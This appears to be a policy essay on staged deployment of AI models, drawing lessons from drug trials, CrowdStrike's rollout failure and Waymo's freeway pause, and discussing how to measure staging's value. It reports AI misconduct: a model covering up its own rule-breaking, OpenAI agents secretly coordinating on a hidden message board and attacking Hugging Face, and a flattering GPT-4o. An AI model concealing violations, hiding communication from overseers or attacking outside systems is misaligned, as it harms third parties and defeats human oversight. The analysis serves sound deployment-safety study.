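Drug companies have tested drugs in stages for decades, and they often stop partway. They usually try a new drug on a few dozen people, then on up to several hundred patients, and finally on hundreds or thousands. An analysis by the trade group BIO of trials from 2011 to 2020 found that 52% of drugs passed the first phase, 29% of those passed the second, and 58% of those passed the third. After regulatory review, about 8% of the drugs that had entered the first phase reached the market.

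Several features of drug trials make stopping easier. The company has to state in advance what it will measure, usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, and needs a regulator's permission to sell it. The drug also stays the same from one phase to the next, while an AI developer may retrain its model between stages. Trials still miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of seeing no case at all. Missed harms are one reason regulators have to withdraw drugs years after approving them.

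Software companies use much shorter stages. They often send an update to a small share of machines, compare crashes and errors there with those on machines that don't have it, and expand the release automatically if the results are good. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and people had to repair many by hand. A release to 1% of machines would have shown the fault within minutes and left perhaps 85,000 computers to repair. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for such updates.

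Staged deployment works well for AI faults that resemble a crash, such as the meaningless answers in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario. It would be much worse at finding flattery, a slow loss of skill among staff or a jailbreak, because a developer's automatic measurements can look normal or even improve despite these problems. For example, users in OpenAI's trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o seemed to like it.

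Waymo expanded its driverless taxi service in stages, by place and type of road. It offered city rides for years before it opened freeway rides to the public. In November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later, Fortune reported that Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

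Because Waymo had added freeways as a separate stage, regulators could remove them and leave passengers with the older service. But years of city driving had not prevented these mistakes, which suggests that success at one stage is weak evidence about conditions that occur only at the next. An AI developer can partly copy this arrangement, for example by allowing a model to write code but not run it. But the boundaries between uses of a model are less clear than those of a freeway, since the same help with code may be useful to a defender or an attacker.

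### Objections to staging

Business strategy scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued in 2004 that companies seldom abandon pilots when they should. A small first investment is valuable only if the company will stop after a bad result, as Tewari's analysis of AI pilots assumes. But managers can nearly always reinterpret a bad result as a reason to try another group of customers or modify the technology. No single result proves that the project has failed, so it continues.

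AI developers are especially exposed to this problem because they can retrain a model and test it again. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck, and retraining doesn't fix the flaw. After five attempts, it has a 41% chance of having passed at least once. Retraining is often the right response, as it was with Mythos Preview, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that developers sometimes abandon a release. Developers can guard against lucky passes by using new tests for each attempt and writing down in advance which results would end the release.

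Stages may also be too short to reveal rare faults. When Anthropic monitored early versions of Mythos Preview, it found clear cases of the model covering up its own rule-breaking in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. A developer would need to examine about three million sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million. If 50 partners each ran 1,000 sessions a day, that would take 60 days, almost the whole time between the launches of Mythos Preview and Fable 5. A 24-hour review would cover only 50,000 sessions. It therefore makes more sense to base the length of a stage on the amount and variety of use than on a fixed number of days. For very rare faults that would be catastrophic, no practical stage is long enough, and the developer has to rely on limits such as the payment cap described earlier.

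Early users in a staged deployment differ from later ones. Anthropic chose Mythos partners because they defended important software, so they were unlikely to try to misuse the model. Software companies avoid this problem by randomly choosing the first machines to receive an update, which makes them resemble the rest. Random selection would be a good way to find accidental faults in an AI model, but a random 1% of the public will include some attackers. A developer worried about misuse is probably better off paying skilled people to imitate attackers, although paid testers may miss what a much larger crowd would try.

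Restricted releases can also reach people the developer did not select. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where to find the model partly from leaked information about the company's habits. They reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks, but they still had access two weeks later. Because they had no copy of the weights, Anthropic could in principle cut them off, but only after it learned that they had access.

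Finally, using a model internally before release can itself cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and acknowledged that it had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Anthropic's incidents with Mythos Preview were less serious, but also involved a model that had passed its early checks.

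Companies can reply that they have to use a model somewhere to learn how it behaves, and that their own staff are easier to monitor than the public. This is a reason to treat the start of internal use as a deployment decision. California's Senate Bill 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to publish how they review risk assessments before deploying a frontier model or using it extensively inside the company.

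### What comparison would show an effect

To find out whether staging lowers reversal costs, researchers would need to know what the same releases would have cost to reverse without it. Comparing staged releases with immediate ones could badly mislead them, because developers are most likely to stage the models that worry them. Suppose a dangerous model has a 40% chance of a costly withdrawal if it is released to everyone at once and a 20% chance if it is staged, while an ordinary model released to everyone at once has a 10% chance. If developers stage only the dangerous models, costly withdrawals will be twice as common among staged releases as among immediate ones, even though staging halved the risk for the dangerous models.

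Researchers could make the fairest comparison by randomly assigning similar releases to staged or immediate access and measuring the total losses from each, including harm during the stages and benefits lost through delay. No developer should release a dangerous model to everyone for an experiment, but many could run this one with minor updates. If staging cut the chance of a costly withdrawal from 10% to 5%, researchers would need more than 400 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies that update their software every day could reach that number, but it would take decades with major frontier models.

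Switching costs are easier to study. A developer could give customers access to a model on randomly chosen dates and, when it retires the model, measure how long each group takes to move off it. This would show how quickly customers come to depend on the model. The experiment would be much less useful for studying how danger is detected, because once the first group finds a fault, the developer will protect all the other groups too.

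None of the 2026 cases includes a comparison of this kind. Nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or whether OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra after a launch. The internal incidents at Anthropic and the cancellation at OpenAI show that companies can learn things during a stage that lead them to change a model or a decision. These cases don't show how often this happens or how much it lowers reversal costs, particularly since companies may not announce stages from which they learned nothing.
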